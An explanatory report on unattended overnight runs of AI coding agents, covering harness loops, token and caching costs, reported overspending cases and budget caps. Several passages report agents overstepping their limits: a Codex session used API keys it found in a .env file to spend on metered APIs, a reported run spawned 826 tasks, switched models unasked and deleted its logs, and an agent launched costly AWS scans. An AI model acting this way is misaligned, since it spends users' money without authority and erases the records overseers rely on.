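# Running AI coding agents unattended overnight: runaway costs, iteration caps, permission prompts and sandboxes

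## How a coding agent runs without supervision, and how its cost adds up

An AI coding agent is a language model that reads and edits code, runs commands and acts on the results in a repeated cycle. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two of the best known. A developer can watch the agent and approve each step, or describe a task in the evening and read the result in the morning. The second arrangement is an *unattended run*, in which no person is available to approve, correct or stop the agent. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026), Claude Code can schedule its own future work, run in the cloud with nobody present, and delegate to as many as a thousand copies of itself in a single run.

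An agent running overnight can spend far more than its user intended, or take an action its user would have refused. The worst kind of overspending is a *runaway loop*, a run that keeps spending without getting nearer to its goal. Developers limit spending with an *iteration cap* (a fixed maximum number of passes, after which the run stops), a *hard spending limit* (a sum of money at which the provider refuses further paid calls) and a *completion check* (a test of whether the task is done). A *spending alert* only sends a message when the bill reaches a set sum, which does little for someone asleep. To guard against unwanted actions, developers use a *permission prompt*, which asks a person to approve an action before the agent takes it, and a *sandbox*, an environment in which the operating system or a virtual machine limits the files and network addresses the agent can reach.

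### The cycle, and where a permission prompt interrupts it

A language model can only generate text, so a program called the *harness* carries out the actions it requests. Anthropic illustrates the cycle with the prompt "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The harness sends the model that prompt, along with standing instructions and descriptions of the available tools. The model responds with a request to run the test suite. The harness runs it and returns the output, which shows three failures. The model requests two files and receives their contents. It then requests an edit and another test run, and this time every test passes. Finally, the model writes a sentence reporting the fix. Because that response contains no tool request, the harness ends the run.

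This job took four *turns*, where a turn is one call to the model together with the tool actions it triggers. Some vendors use the word more broadly. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, counts everything between a user's message and the agent's final answer as one turn, which can include hundreds of tool calls. Anthropic's documentation of the `/goal` command also uses this broader sense. An instruction to stop after 20 turns can therefore mean 20 model calls or several thousand, depending on the definition.

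By default, the model decides how long the run lasts. Anthropic says this is fine for well-scoped tasks but warns that open-ended prompts, such as "improve this codebase", can run long. Stopping too early bothers overnight users just as much. If the agent reports success at 11:30 p.m. with work left to do, the machine sits idle until morning.

A permission prompt appears after the model requests a command and before the harness runs it. Users can avoid many of these prompts by approving some tools or commands in advance (such as reading files, or anything that starts with `npm`) and blocking others. If the user refuses a request, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result, and it typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. If the user is asleep, an interactive session waits for an answer, so a prompt about one test command can hold it up all night.

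So people who run agents overnight tend to remove permission prompts. A *skip-permissions mode* lets the agent act without asking for approval. Anthropic's version is `bypassPermissions`, which the company reserves for containers and other isolated environments. Claude Code's *auto mode* uses a classifier model, instead of a person, to allow or block risky actions. Daytime users also have a reason to want fewer prompts, because approving many in a row causes *approval fatigue*, a loss of attention.

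### Keeping the agent going past its first answer

Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, separates the internal cycle, which every harness supplies, from an outer loop that a person designs around it. The outer loop starts the agent, checks its output and decides whether to run it again. One pass through the outer loop is an *iteration*, which usually contains many turns. The cost of an outer loop depends mainly on how it handles the *context*, which is all the text the harness sends the model on a turn, including the session history. Some loops start each iteration with an empty context, and others carry over the old one.

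The simplest way to run an agent unattended is to have a script launch it non-interactively with a prompt. The cycle runs until the agent gives its final answer, and then the program exits. Each launch starts a new session unless the script resumes an earlier one, in which case Claude Code restores the full conversation, including its files.

A timer can launch the agent instead. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes two commands for this. `/schedule` creates a routine in the cloud that runs independently of any open session, so it doesn't include an earlier conversation. `/loop` re-runs a prompt at an interval on the user's own computer and stops when the computer is turned off. Soldani classes `/loop` as session-scoped, which means that each repeat adds to the same context. Anthropic's example checks a code submission every five minutes, which comes to 96 checks between 11 p.m. and 7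 a.m. Macedo counts such an arrangement as a loop only if something about one run changes what the next one does, and otherwise considers it a one-shot job on a timer.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *What is loop engineering* traces the fashion for outer loops to a cruder device. The software engineer Geoffrey Huntley showed it to about fifteen engineers at a San Francisco meetup on 19 June 2025, according to DreamHost's *The Ralph Wiggum Loop, From First Principles*, and published it the next month as "Ralph Wiggum as a software engineer", after the hapless boy in *The Simpsons*. The whole program fits on one line:

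`while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude ; done`

The shell reads the task from a file, passes it to Claude Code, waits for Claude Code to exit, and repeats. The condition after `while` is always true, so the loop as written runs forever, even after the agent has finished the task.

Each Ralph iteration starts with an empty context, so the agent can learn about earlier iterations only from what is on disk, such as the changed files, the version history in git and perhaps a progress log. Huntley intends this. In Dev Interrupted's *Inventing the Ralph Wiggum Loop*, he explains the loop as a way to control what goes into the context and to manage "context rot", the decline in a model's work as its context fills up.

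Anthropic then turned the idea into a plugin that works quite differently inside. A *hook* is a script that the harness runs at a set point in the cycle, and a *stop hook* runs when the agent tries to finish. The plugin's stop hook blocks the exit and sends the original prompt back until the agent prints an agreed phrase or the number of iterations reaches a cap. The listing for Anthropic's *Ralph Loop*, which shows 196,527 installs, describes this as running Claude in a "while-true loop" and mentions that file changes and git history survive between iterations. The conversation also survives. *I mostly stopped using Ralph* (2026) quotes the hook's source code to show that everything happens in one session, so the model at iteration 7 still has iteration 3 in its context, including any bad decisions. The post objects to the extra tokens and the clutter. Keeping the conversation may also help,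 since an agent that can see a failed attempt can avoid repeating it, while a fresh one has to catch up on the work every time.

Claude Code's `/goal` command, which Inventive HQ dates to version 2.1.139 of 11 May 2026, is also a stop hook. The user types a condition, such as all tests in a certain folder passing. Each time the agent finishes a response, the harness sends the condition and the conversation so far to a small, fast model, which returns "met", "not yet met" or "impossible". If the result is "not yet met", the agent resumes work with the small model's reason as guidance. The small model can't run commands or open files, so its result is based only on the conversation. According to Anthropic, all of this happens in the current session, where context accumulates as it does with the plugin. Setting a goal doesn't change the permission mode, so an overnight run in manual mode can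 still stall at a permission prompt. OpenAI's Codex has a goal feature too, and OpenAI advises naming one objective and one stopping condition.

Max Kanat-Alexander, an engineer cited in The Pragmatic Engineer, thinks the outer loop may have been a temporary hack until harnesses could do the same from a single prompt. The plugin and `/goal` are consistent with this. But when the loop moved inside the harness, iterations no longer started with an empty context, and a user who thinks of all these as "running Ralph" could easily miss the change.

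| Method | What starts the next pass | Context at the start of a pass | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-interactive script | The script | Empty, unless the script resumes a session | The model's final answer |
| `/schedule` | A clock, in the cloud | Empty | The user turns the routine off |
| `/loop` | A clock, on the user's computer | Carried over | The user cancels, the work completes or the computer goes off |
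| Ralph shell loop | The shell, as soon as the agent exits | Empty | Nothing, in the one-line version |
| Ralph Loop plugin | A stop hook | Carried over | The agreed phrase or the iteration cap |
| `/goal` | A stop hook that consults a second model | Carried over | A verdict of met or impossible, or an error the user has to fix |

### Adding up the tokens

Providers measure and bill text in *tokens*, each about three quarters of an English word, though the ratio varies by model. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, newer Claude models split the same text into roughly 30% more tokens than older ones. Input and output have separate prices. Output costs more per token, but input dominates a long run because the model needs the whole history on every call. Codex, for instance, resends everything each time, and Bolin acknowledges that the amount of data sent grows quadratically over a conversation.

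Suppose the context starts at *c* tokens, which cover the standing instructions, the tool descriptions and the task. Suppose it then grows by *g* tokens per turn, made up of what the model writes and what the tools return. The first turn sends *c* tokens, the second *c* + *g*, the third *c* + 2*g*, and turn number *N* sends *c* + (*N* − 1)*g*. In the sum, *c* appears *N* times, and *g* appears 0 + 1 + 2 + … + (*N* − 1) times, which comes to *N*(*N* − 1)/2. So *N* turns send

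*Nc* + *gN*(*N* − 1)/2

input tokens. The first term rises in step with the number of turns. The second rises with its square, and it overtakes the first once *N* passes 1 + 2*c*/*g*.

With illustrative values of *c* = 20,000 and *g* = 2,000, the second term exceeds the first after turn 21. Real growth is uneven, since one large file or one command with long output can add thousands of tokens in a single turn. Fifty turns send 1 million + 2.45 million = 3.45 million tokens. Four hundred turns send 8 million + 159.6 million = 167.6 million, about 49 times as many tokens for eight times the turns. Splitting the same 400 turns into eight fresh sessions of 50, as a Ralph shell loop might, sends 8 × 3.45 million = 27.6 million tokens, about a sixth of the single session's total.

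In November 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Opus 5.5, which the company recommends for long-running coding work, at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. The model accepts up to a million tokens of context at the same per-token rates, so the 400-turn session, whose last call sends 818,000 tokens, fits within the limit. The right-hand column of the table is for prompt caching, which the next part explains.

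| Run | Input tokens | Input cost at full price | Input cost with caching throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 turns, one session | 3.45 million | $13.80 | $1.26 |
| 400 turns, one session | 167.6 million | $670.40 | $37.45 |
| 400 turns, eight fresh sessions | 27.6 million | $110.40 | $10.05 |

Output adds at most $16 to the cost of the 400 turns, with or without caching, if everything the model writes stays in the context (400 × 2,000 tokens at $20 per million). That is a very small part of the total at full price, but a noticeable part of it with caching.

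The comparison slightly favors fresh sessions because it treats all their turns as useful. If each one spends its first 10 turns finding out where the last one left off, 400 useful turns take ten sessions and send 34.5 million tokens, which is still about a fifth of what the single long session sends. One long session would be cheaper only if re-reading took up most of every fresh session.

Late turns also cost much more than early ones. At full price, the first call in the long session costs 8 cents and the last costs $3.27, so an agent that gets stuck near turn 400 costs about forty times as much per turn as one that gets stuck at the start. An overnight session that runs well for hours before getting stuck may already have reached these expensive turns.

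### Caching, summaries and subagents

With *prompt caching*, almost nobody should have to pay the full price. The provider stores context it has already processed, so sending it again soon afterwards costs less. On Opus 5.5, writing text to the cache costs $5 per million tokens, a quarter more than plain input, and reading it back costs $0.20, a twentieth of plain input. This suits an agent's cycle well, since each call repeats the previous one and adds a little at the end. In the example, the long session writes each of its 818,000 tokens to the cache once, for $4.09, and reads 166.8 million tokens from it, for $33.36.

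Bolin writes that with cache hits, the computation needed to run the model grows linearly with the length of the conversation. The bill still grows faster than that, because Anthropic charges for every token it reads from the cache. The discount shrinks the quadratic term but doesn't remove it, so eight times as many turns now cost about 30 times as much. The discount also varies by model, and on most other Claude models a cache read costs a tenth of the input price. The same 400 turns on the older Opus 5 would cost about $88.50 with caching.

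All of this assumes that the cache still exists at the next call. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* gives a default lifetime of five minutes, which each read renews, and an optional one-hour lifetime, for which cache writes cost twice the input price. If each turn includes a build that takes over nine minutes, an eight-hour run has about 50 turns, and every call arrives after the five-minute cache has expired and writes the whole context again. Input for the run then costs $17.25, which is more than it would cost without caching. It would cost $1.26 if the five-minute cache lasted between calls, or about $1.61 with the one-hour cache. The cache also expires if a permission prompt waits until morning.

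According to *Claude Code prompt caching explained*, written by a user, Claude Code sets the cache lifetime to an hour on a subscription and five minutes once the user moves on to paid usage credits. In that user's figures, the cache supplied 96 to 99% of the context after pauses of under an hour, and 10% after longer ones.

Changes in the middle of a session can also void the cache, because it works only for an exact match from the start of the text. In Codex, switching the model or the set of tools does this. An external server that supplies tools can also change its list while the agent is running, without any action by the user. The Codex team once introduced a bug that caused cache misses by listing these tools in an inconsistent order. In Claude Code, switching the model forces a full recomputation, and according to Anthropic, so does changing the effort level (how much the model reasons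 before it answers) on most models. Near the end of the long example session, a call that misses the cache costs about $4.09, compared with 17 cents for a normal cached call.

The harness can also shorten the context through *compaction*, which replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary. If the example run compacted every 50 turns, down to 30,000 tokens, its 400 turns would send about 32 million tokens, including the calls that write the summaries, which is close to the figure for fresh sessions. Any ceiling on the context makes the growth in tokens sent linear again, because with at most *L* tokens per call, *N* turns cannot send more than *NL*. But Claude Code compacts automatically only when the context nears the model's limit, so a larger window lets the quadratic growth continue for longer. With room for a million tokens, the example session could get through all 400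 turns without compacting.

Compaction costs money, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may also be lost in the summary. These could include a rule the user gave before going to bed, such as "do not touch the production settings". Anthropic advises users to keep lasting rules in the project's instruction file, `CLAUDE.md`, because Claude Code sends it again with every request. This preserves the wording of the rules but doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow them.

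*Subagents* are copies of the agent that do parts of the job for the main one. Each works in its own context and returns only its final answer, so the main agent's context grows by that answer instead of the whole transcript. Eight subagents of 50 turns each send the same 27.6 million tokens as eight fresh sessions, plus whatever the main agent uses, which is still fewer than one long session would send.

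Time limits how much a single agent can spend overnight, because it can make only so many calls before morning. Eight agents running in parallel spend about eight times as fast. Anthropic notes that Claude Code's workflows can start hundreds of agents and suggests trying one on a small part of the work first. If a thousand agents, Soldani's upper figure, each took 50 turns the size of those in the example, the input would cost about $1,260 with perfect caching and $13,800 without caching.

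Almost none of these prices come with measurements from real overnight runs. Sivaram, in *The Ralph Wiggum Approach*, estimates that a loop of 50 iterations on a large codebase can easily cost $50 to $100 or more, but doesn't show how the estimate was calculated. At the cached prices above, fifty fresh sessions of 50 turns would cost about $63, excluding output, so the estimate is at least plausible for loops of that size.

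### A flat fee or a meter

What happens when a run does not stop depends on how the user pays. Subscribers pay a fixed fee for an allowance of use. Sivaram warns them that a loop will bring them to their usage limits sooner, at which point the work halts. Under `/goal`, Claude Code pauses the goal but keeps it set. The likely result is a wasted night and no allowance left when the developer wants to work in the morning. A session can also wait for the limit to reset and then continue by itself, so a runaway loop can use up the next allowance too.

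Metered billing charges for every token, whether or not the call is useful. The Pragmatic Engineer observes that loops get expensive fast for companies paying these rates. If the customer has paid in advance, spending stops when the credit balance runs out, because the calls fail and Claude Code clears the goal. Subscribers who continue on paid usage credits switch to metered billing, possibly in the middle of the night.

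Anthropic offers no prepaid credits to customers who use its Claude platform through Amazon's cloud marketplace. It meters their usage hourly and invoices them monthly in arrears. A runaway loop on such an account keeps adding charges until the agent stops, a person steps in or a preset limit takes effect.

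## Reported cases of agents overspending while nobody watched

The most reliable accounts of overspending come from people who went through their own bills. In *AI makes mistakes, too*, Albergotti (2026) describes a bill that grew during his two-week trip to Europe. Albergotti edits technology coverage at the news site Semafor and isn't a software developer, but he had used OpenAI's Codex for months. After a glitch erased his Codex chats, he reinstalled the app and asked the agent to revive an ambitious project. It began reviewing the same data over and over. The agent ran on a Mac Mini that he accessed remotely, and he didn't check on it while abroad because his connection was poor.

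When he returned home in July 2026, he found that OpenAI had been charging him $5 at a time, on some days more than 20 times, to top up his Codex credits automatically. He had never set a limit on these top-ups. The nearly one hundred charges came to just under $500, and OpenAI gave him no refund. The cause is less certain. Codex's explanation was that the agent had taken its prompt, which Codex itself had written, "too literally". Albergotti mentions no log that would confirm this, and a language model can produce a plausible reason for a failure without evidence.

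An AI agent cost Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the software company Maxio, $1,000 in one weekend, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens*. Jenkins noticed when he checked his usage dashboard while out at dinner, where he was working on a project with Claude from his phone. His account automatically added $1,000 whenever the balance ran out. He had no limit, although many of his employees have to ask for approval when they reach theirs.

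This run was only partly unattended. Jenkins blames the agent's mistakes for much of the waste, but he also describes chatting along and asking for "more of that" until the project had gone somewhere he didn't want. Nobody has worked out how much of the $1,000 went to useful work. The refill size also affected how much warning he could get. Albergotti's loop left dozens of small charges on his card, any of which could have alerted him, while Jenkins may have had only one charge.

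### A session that found another way to pay

In *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, posted on OpenAI's forum, a developer describes an agent that ran up a bill by following its instructions. In mid-July 2026, the developer split a large image and video analysis job among ten Codex sessions on a ChatGPT subscription and told each one to keep working until it had finished its batch. The instructions banned the ChatGPT website but didn't mention OpenAI's metered API, because the developer had no plan to use it. But the agents' working folder contained a `.env` file with the keys the developer's own application used for the OpenAI and Google Gemini APIs.

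One of the ten sessions wrote Python scripts that used those keys to send the work directly to the metered APIs. On 19 July, the scripts made 1,917 requests to OpenAI and used 62.2 million tokens, which cost about $453. OpenAI recharged the developer's card three times that day, for a total of $329.25. The July bill was $812.47, despite the developer's $600 spending limit and alerts at 80% and 100%. Google also charged for Gemini calls, but the live application used the same key, so the developer can't tell how much of that spending came from the agent.

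Codex's request log contained none of these calls because the scripts Codex had started contacted the providers directly. The developer therefore learned about the spending from the billing dashboard. OpenAI support confirmed that such traffic counts as API usage, separate from the subscription, and closed the first case without compensation.

This is the best-documented case, with a billing export, invoices and a transcript, but the order of events is less certain than the post's title implies. In the developer's excerpts from the 4,439-line transcript, the first script appears at line 1, the agent is already waiting for API responses by line 1,100, and the notice that the subscription has run out comes at the very end. A session with no quota left can't call its own model, so it could hardly have written new scripts then. Perhaps the session had hit an earlier limit that the transcript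 doesn't include. Otherwise, the agent turned to the paid keys while it still had subscription quota, and the limit didn't prompt the switch. The developer maintains in the replies that the limit came first.

Whatever the order, the requests did the work the developer had assigned, so this wasn't a runaway loop. A check on the agent's progress would have shown plenty of progress. Another forum member argued that the agent had in effect treated access to a billable key as authority to spend. The developer agreed, and now tells agents to record their state and stop when they reach a usage limit.

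*AI Agents Are Burning Through Bills Overnight*, from DevToolsPicks, gives a secondhand account of a similar switch from a flat fee to metered billing. In March 2026, a subscriber to Anthropic's Max plan asked an Anthropic agent how to schedule overnight Claude Code runs and ended up with $1,800 in API charges within two days.

### The $6,000 overnight loop

The case that other sites have retold most often, and the hardest to explain, comes from a spring 2026 Reddit post, *I accidentally burned ~$6,000 of Claude usage overnight with one command*. The user, procrastinator_eng, reported waking up to an email saying that the account's Claude usage limit was gone. The night before, the user had set Claude Code's `/loop` command to check open pull requests (proposed code changes awaiting review) every 30 minutes and forgotten about it. Local session logs showed that it had run 46 times over 26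 hours on Claude Opus 4.7. The user estimated that the loop and a long analytics session left open at the same time cost roughly $6,000 in total.

The post also gave an explanation that others have since repeated. The loop's conversation had grown to about 800,000 tokens by hour 20. The checks were half an hour apart and the cache lasted five minutes, so each check had to write the whole conversation to the cache again. A Ukrainian retelling, 24tv.ua's *Розробник втратив тисячі доларів, залишивши ШІ-помічника працювати на всю ніч*, says 800,000 tokens were written 48 times a day and reports the user's "usage" as a bill.

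The calculated cost is far below the reported one. Writing 800,000 tokens to the cache 48 times comes to 38.4 million tokens. Opus 4.7 input costs $5 per million tokens, and a five-minute cache write costs $6.25 per million, so the total is $240. This is an overestimate, because the conversation reached 800,000 tokens only towards the end. If it grew steadily by 20,000 tokens per check, the 46 checks would write about 21.6 million tokens, for $135.

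Each check probably took several calls to the model, since the agent had to fetch the pull requests before reporting on them. After the first call writes the cache, each further call reads 800,000 tokens at 50 cents per million, which costs 40 cents. Twenty further calls per check would add $368 over the 46 checks and bring the loop's total to roughly $600. A single loop would need more than 300 calls per check to reach $6,000, which is hard to imagine for a status report.

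AI Productivity's *One Unattended Claude Loop Cost a Developer $6,000 Overnight* estimates 5,000 to 15,000 tokens for one pull request thread and multiplies that by 46 checks. Even the upper figure gives only 690,000 tokens, or $3.45 at the input price. Twenty such threads per check would cost $69. The article also claims that a cap of ten iterations would have kept the cost under $1,500, apparently by dividing the total evenly among the iterations. If the number of tokens written per iteration grew steadily, the first ten iterations would account for only about 5% of them. A cap on the loop also wouldn't have affected the analytics session.

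An edit to the Reddit post may explain the spending better. After some hostile comments, the user explained that "one command" meant `/loop` in general and that loops had been running in parallel in different sessions, on virtual machines as well as a local computer. This is hard to reconcile with the original statement that two sessions had used up the money. The user doesn't say how many loops there were, but ten large ones at about $600 each would account for all of it. The analytics session could also have been expensive, because a long session with many calls can cost far more than 46 short checks.

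In AI Nexus Daily's *I Spent $8,857 Using Claude Code to Build 6 Projects* (2026), a developer who spent the money deliberately reports 47,235 requests and 3.884 billion tokens over 14 days on Opus 4.8, which comes to about 19 cents per request. At that average, $6,000 would pay for about 32,000 requests. Several busy sessions might make that many in 26 hours, but one session checking pull requests every half hour almost certainly wouldn't.

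It's also possible that nobody paid $6,000. The user mentions usage and a usage limit but no invoice, and reports that Anthropic's dashboard showed only a fraction of the sum. The user attributes the gap to a reporting lag of several days. But an estimate from local logs depends heavily on how it treats cached text, and pricing cache reads as ordinary input would make them look ten times as expensive as they are. A Codex user on OpenAI's forum made a related mistake in *GPT-5.6*, a thread about a session with 25,000 calls and no results. The user first described 9.31 billion logged tokens as billed, then withdrew this because 97.9% of them were "cached replay".

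The parallel loops and the analytics session together are the most likely explanation, though an inflated estimate may have contributed. The warning about idle loops still holds. Kilo's *This Slash Command Was Quietly Costing Me $800 a Day* describes the same pattern in a loop that polled for test results. The session made 496 requests, almost all of them from the loop, and nearly twice as many as either of two other sessions. When failing tests had to run again, the loop waited longer, and the cache could expire in that time. Kilo sells coding tools, so it has an interest in the subject, but the mechanism is consistent with Anthropic's published cache rules.

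### Larger sums and weaker records

Two automations that each seem harmless alone can also form a loop. In *I Accidentally Spent 1.5 Million Yen on Claude*, a developer describes a company that had set Claude Code Review, an automatic reviewer, to run whenever anyone pushed new code. The company had also given an agent permission to respond to review comments. The agent read a comment, fixed the code and pushed the fix. That push started another review, which produced more comments for the agent to answer.

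This cost 1.5 million yen, or about $10,000, in a day. The company noticed only as it approached its organization-wide limit of $10,000. The developer thought that limit was much too high for a final safeguard and that a person should have confirmed each round. No one had typed a loop command, and each automation had a sensible stopping point, so a user checking either one alone wouldn't have found a loop.

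Agents can spend money on more than tokens. In May 2026, an agent working for a user called JertLinc3522 tried to join DN42, a network where hobbyists practice running the technology behind the internet's backbone. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) describes the encounter from the network's side. On 9 May the agent asked DN42's administrators to register it so that it could index the network, and mentioned that its Amazon Web Services (AWS) key would expire the following week. The administrators replied that it should read the instructions.

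Later that day it submitted a plan anyway. According to *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* (2026), the agent proposed to scan the address block fd00::/8 every hour at 100 gigabits per second and started five large AWS servers to do it. That block contains 2^120 addresses, about 1.3 × 10^36. At that rate, a single pass would take around 4 × 10^17 years, even if every bit sent could test one address.

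The operator shut the agent down within 24 hours and reported a bill of $6,531.30, which AWS later reduced to $1,894. Cross (2026), in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network*, attributes most of the bill to a retry problem. When a deployment failed, the agent submitted the same template again, and each attempt created duplicate servers and load balancers. The network's members also added to the cost. Lan Tian's post has sections on wasting the agent's outgoing AWS traffic and on "tarpits", traps meant to keep a language model busy with worthless material. Nobody has worked out how much of the waste came from the agent and how much from its opponents. A limit on model tokens would not have applied to the AWS charges.

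Cross also identifies Lan Tian as the agent's operator, although Lan Tian wrote as a member of the network the agent was trying to scan. This discrepancy matters because the largest reported sum comes from another article by Cross. *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* (Cross, 2026) reports that a user asked Codex on 10 July 2026 to validate the interface of one product module. The agent started 826 child tasks, switched to a more capable model without asking, and also worked on servers, login systems, audits and release preparation. It deleted most of its logs. Cross estimates the cost at $78,000 and says the user had no spending protections. The user's own report has not been found.

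The estimate is at least possible given the number of tokens used. Cross reports that local counters recorded about 147.9 billion tokens for one group of 104 child tasks. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw creator burns through $1.3 million in OpenAI API tokens* reports that the programmer Peter Steinberger deliberately used 603 billion Codex tokens in a month, which he said would have cost around $300,000 without the more expensive fast mode. At that rate of about 50 cents per million tokens, 147.9 billion tokens would cost about $74,000.

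But this only tests the price. The counters average 1.4 billion tokens per task, and if they count the same context repeatedly, as the logs in *GPT-5.6* did, they are a poor measure of how much distinct work took place. They also don't show what the user was actually billed. If the agent did delete its logs, the user may never find out why it started the extra tasks.

Codex did not add up the tokens used by its subagents and parallel threads until the 0.147 test versions, according to *Codex CLI Rollout Token Budgets* (2026). The 826-task run used an earlier version, 0.144.0-alpha.4, and so lacked this safeguard.

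Two other figures are often cited alongside these. The $50,000 case in a Google Cloud and Mandiant report involved an accounting agent, so it is a warning about agents with spending power in general but weak evidence about coding agents. The story of a $47,000 loop shouldn't count as a documented case because there is no bill or log that readers can check.

### Khan's catalogue of budget overruns

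*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) presents a more systematic collection of cases from open-source software, drawn from GitHub issues (public bug reports filed by users) about agents exceeding their budgets. Khan chose projects with at least 1,000 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks) that either offered a budget setting or had an issue about overspending, then searched for terms such as "infinite loop", "runaway" and "token limit". An issue qualified if it contained a loss or a token count, a specific mechanism, or an acknowledgement from the project's maintainers.

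This produced 110 entries from 21 projects between 2023 and April 2026. Khan counts 63 as confirmed overruns, meaning that a user reported reproducible symptoms in a real deployment, but not necessarily that anyone checked the invoice. Another 28 are gaps that maintainers acknowledged, 14 are requests for a budget feature, and five are borderline.

Khan collected the entries in two main batches. In summer 2025, a broad search found about 950 candidates, which a language model filtered before Khan read them, and 76 were kept. In autumn 2025, a direct search by hand added 33. The dates don't quite fit, because these two batches account for 109 of the 110 entries, yet 15 entries date from 2026. Khan mentions later additions, but the totals leave room for only one. *Token Budgets* is a single-author preprint, and peer review might have caught this discrepancy.

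Khan sorts all 110 entries, including those that aren't confirmed overruns, into eight mechanisms.

| Mechanism | Entries | Projects | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry loop | 27 | 12 | The agent repeats a step and pays for every attempt |
| Poor cost visibility | 22 | 9 | The software misses or misreports usage |
| Context growth | 13 | 7 | Calls carry ever more text |
| Storage growth | 13 | 5 | Stored data multiplies the cost |
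| No working budget control | 12 | 6 | The software has no overall spending cap, or has one that fails |
| Delegation | 11 | 6 | Several subagents draw on the same budget at once |
| Dropped settings | 6 | 3 | Options meant for the model provider disappear without an error |
| Images and other media | 6 | 2 | Media inflate the number of tokens |

A retry loop can start with an attempt that costs a few cents and continue until somebody notices. Two of the entries concern loops in Claude Code's compaction, the step meant to shorten the context. One user spent $235 in four days this way, and the log of the other issue refers to at least ten more reports with the same symptoms between August and December 2025. Anthropic's tool therefore had a recurring fault, and the user's prompt may not have contributed to it.

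Context can grow where the user never sees it. In Mastra, a framework for building agents, a component that used a model to observe the agent's work sent up to 2 million tokens in a single call. In smolagents, another framework, a maintainer said the team had decided not to shorten the record of earlier steps because doing so would introduce silent errors. That's a reasonable position, but it uses more tokens. In another case, one picture encoded as text brought the context to 31 times its limit.

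Subagents that share a budget can overspend even if each one checks the balance first. Suppose three subagents share $10. Each checks the balance, sees $10 and starts a job costing $8. The balance was correct at each check, but together the jobs cost $24. This is a race condition, a fault that depends on the order in which parallel processes act, so a setup that passed every test with one agent can still overspend with three.

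Khan's classification is more reliable for the type of case than for the mechanism. A second person, who hadn't seen Khan's labels, classified the same material. Khan measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.837 for the type of case, with 12 disagreements in 113 ratings, but only 0.44 for the mechanism. The raters agreed well about poor cost visibility (0.78) and fairly well about media (0.65), but the other mechanisms overlapped. For example, an agent that retries a failed call while its context grows could reasonably belong in either of two rows. Khan calls the eight groups exploratory, and the table doesn't reliably show that retry loops are twice as common as context growth.

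The stronger figure, 0.837, shows that two people can consistently label entries as bugs the project had fixed (27 entries), bugs it hadn't fixed (55), statements by maintainers (7) or feature requests (21). It doesn't show that they would both arrive at 63, because that count comes from a separate grouping. Khan admits that nobody can recover this grouping by filtering the public data on a single column.

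Khan also found no case in which anyone prevented an overrun before a user had paid for it. This is largely a result of the method, because people rarely file a bug report about money they didn't lose. The speed of repairs is more informative. Maintainers fixed several of the reported faults within two days, so these projects weren't ignoring the problem.

Most losses in the catalogue are smaller than those reported in the news. The largest, about $2,150 from a single user, accounts for much of the total. Larger losses may be rare among users of open-source frameworks, or companies may raise them privately with the provider.

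### How common overruns are

The individual cases and the catalogue can't establish how often unattended runs cost more than their users intended. Neither includes the total number of unattended runs, and the overspending cases in both were collected in ways that distort the count.

Large losses are overrepresented in public reports because they attract readers, while a developer whose agent finishes overnight for $6 has little reason to write about it. Retelling also makes a single case look like several. DevToolsPicks observes that almost everyone in the Reddit thread about the $6,000 loop had a similar story, but a thread with that title attracts people who have one. Overspending can also go unreported, because companies may prefer not to publicize their mistakes and nobody may notice an extra $20 in a monthly bill.

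Khan acknowledges the same problem in the catalogue, which includes projects partly because they had budget failures. It also leaves out closed-source products such as Cursor and anything not written in English. As a check, Khan took 20 popular agent projects without first searching for cost problems and found qualifying issues in 12 of them. That is good evidence that overruns occur across many projects, but it doesn't show how often runs overspend, since a project with a million successful runs and one bad one would count as affected. Only one person classified these issues, many of them from just the title and first comment.

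The catalogue has 18 entries from 2023, 25 from 2024 and 52 from 2025, but this doesn't show that the problem is getting worse. Khan declines to call it a trend because the number of projects and users grew too. The catalogue is also of limited relevance to overnight coding, since only 11 of its 110 entries involve tools that mainly write code (Aider, Claude Code, gpt-engineer and Codex). Most of the rest concern frameworks for building many kinds of agents.

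Lichtenberg cites a survey by the security company WitnessAI in which 68% of US companies reported that at least some of their AI projects had gone over budget in the past year. That figure can include more than runaway loops, since a company can also exceed its budget because employees found the tools useful and used them more than expected.

Providers could count these cases more easily because they have the billing records, but even they would struggle to tell an accident from an ambitious project by the amount spent alone. The developer in AI Nexus Daily, for example, spent more than the Reddit user and panicked a little at the first week's bill, but carried on because the work seemed worth it.

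## Iteration and budget caps inside the agent's loop, and how they did in tests

A cap inside the agent's loop stops the run when a count, such as iterations or dollars spent, reaches a number the user chose beforehand. Nobody has to judge whether the run is an accident or an ambitious project. But a cap limits only what is counted, and every kind of count misses some runaway loops.

| What the cap counts | What it stops | What it misses |
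|---|---|---|
| Iterations | An outer loop that never ends | A single iteration that goes on for hours |
| Turns | A long cycle inside one iteration | Turns that are expensive because the context is huge |
| Tokens | A context that keeps growing | Differences in price between cached input, new input and output |
| Dollars | Expensive calls of any kind | Charges the harness can't see or price |
| Elapsed time | A run that drags on until morning | Many agents spending at once |
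| Repeated identical actions | The same failing command, over and over | A loop that changes some detail each time |

A reasonable cap would not have stopped several of the cases in the previous section. The Codex session that found its developer's API keys spent the money through Python scripts, so a dollar cap in the harness would not have counted that spending. When an automatic reviewer and a coding agent kept triggering each other and cost a company about $10,000, each run ended on its own. A per-run cap resets with every run, so only a cap on the total across both automations could have stopped them. The agent that tried to scan the DN42 network resubmitted the same template whenever a deployment failed, so a cap on repeated actions might have stopped it after three or four attempts.

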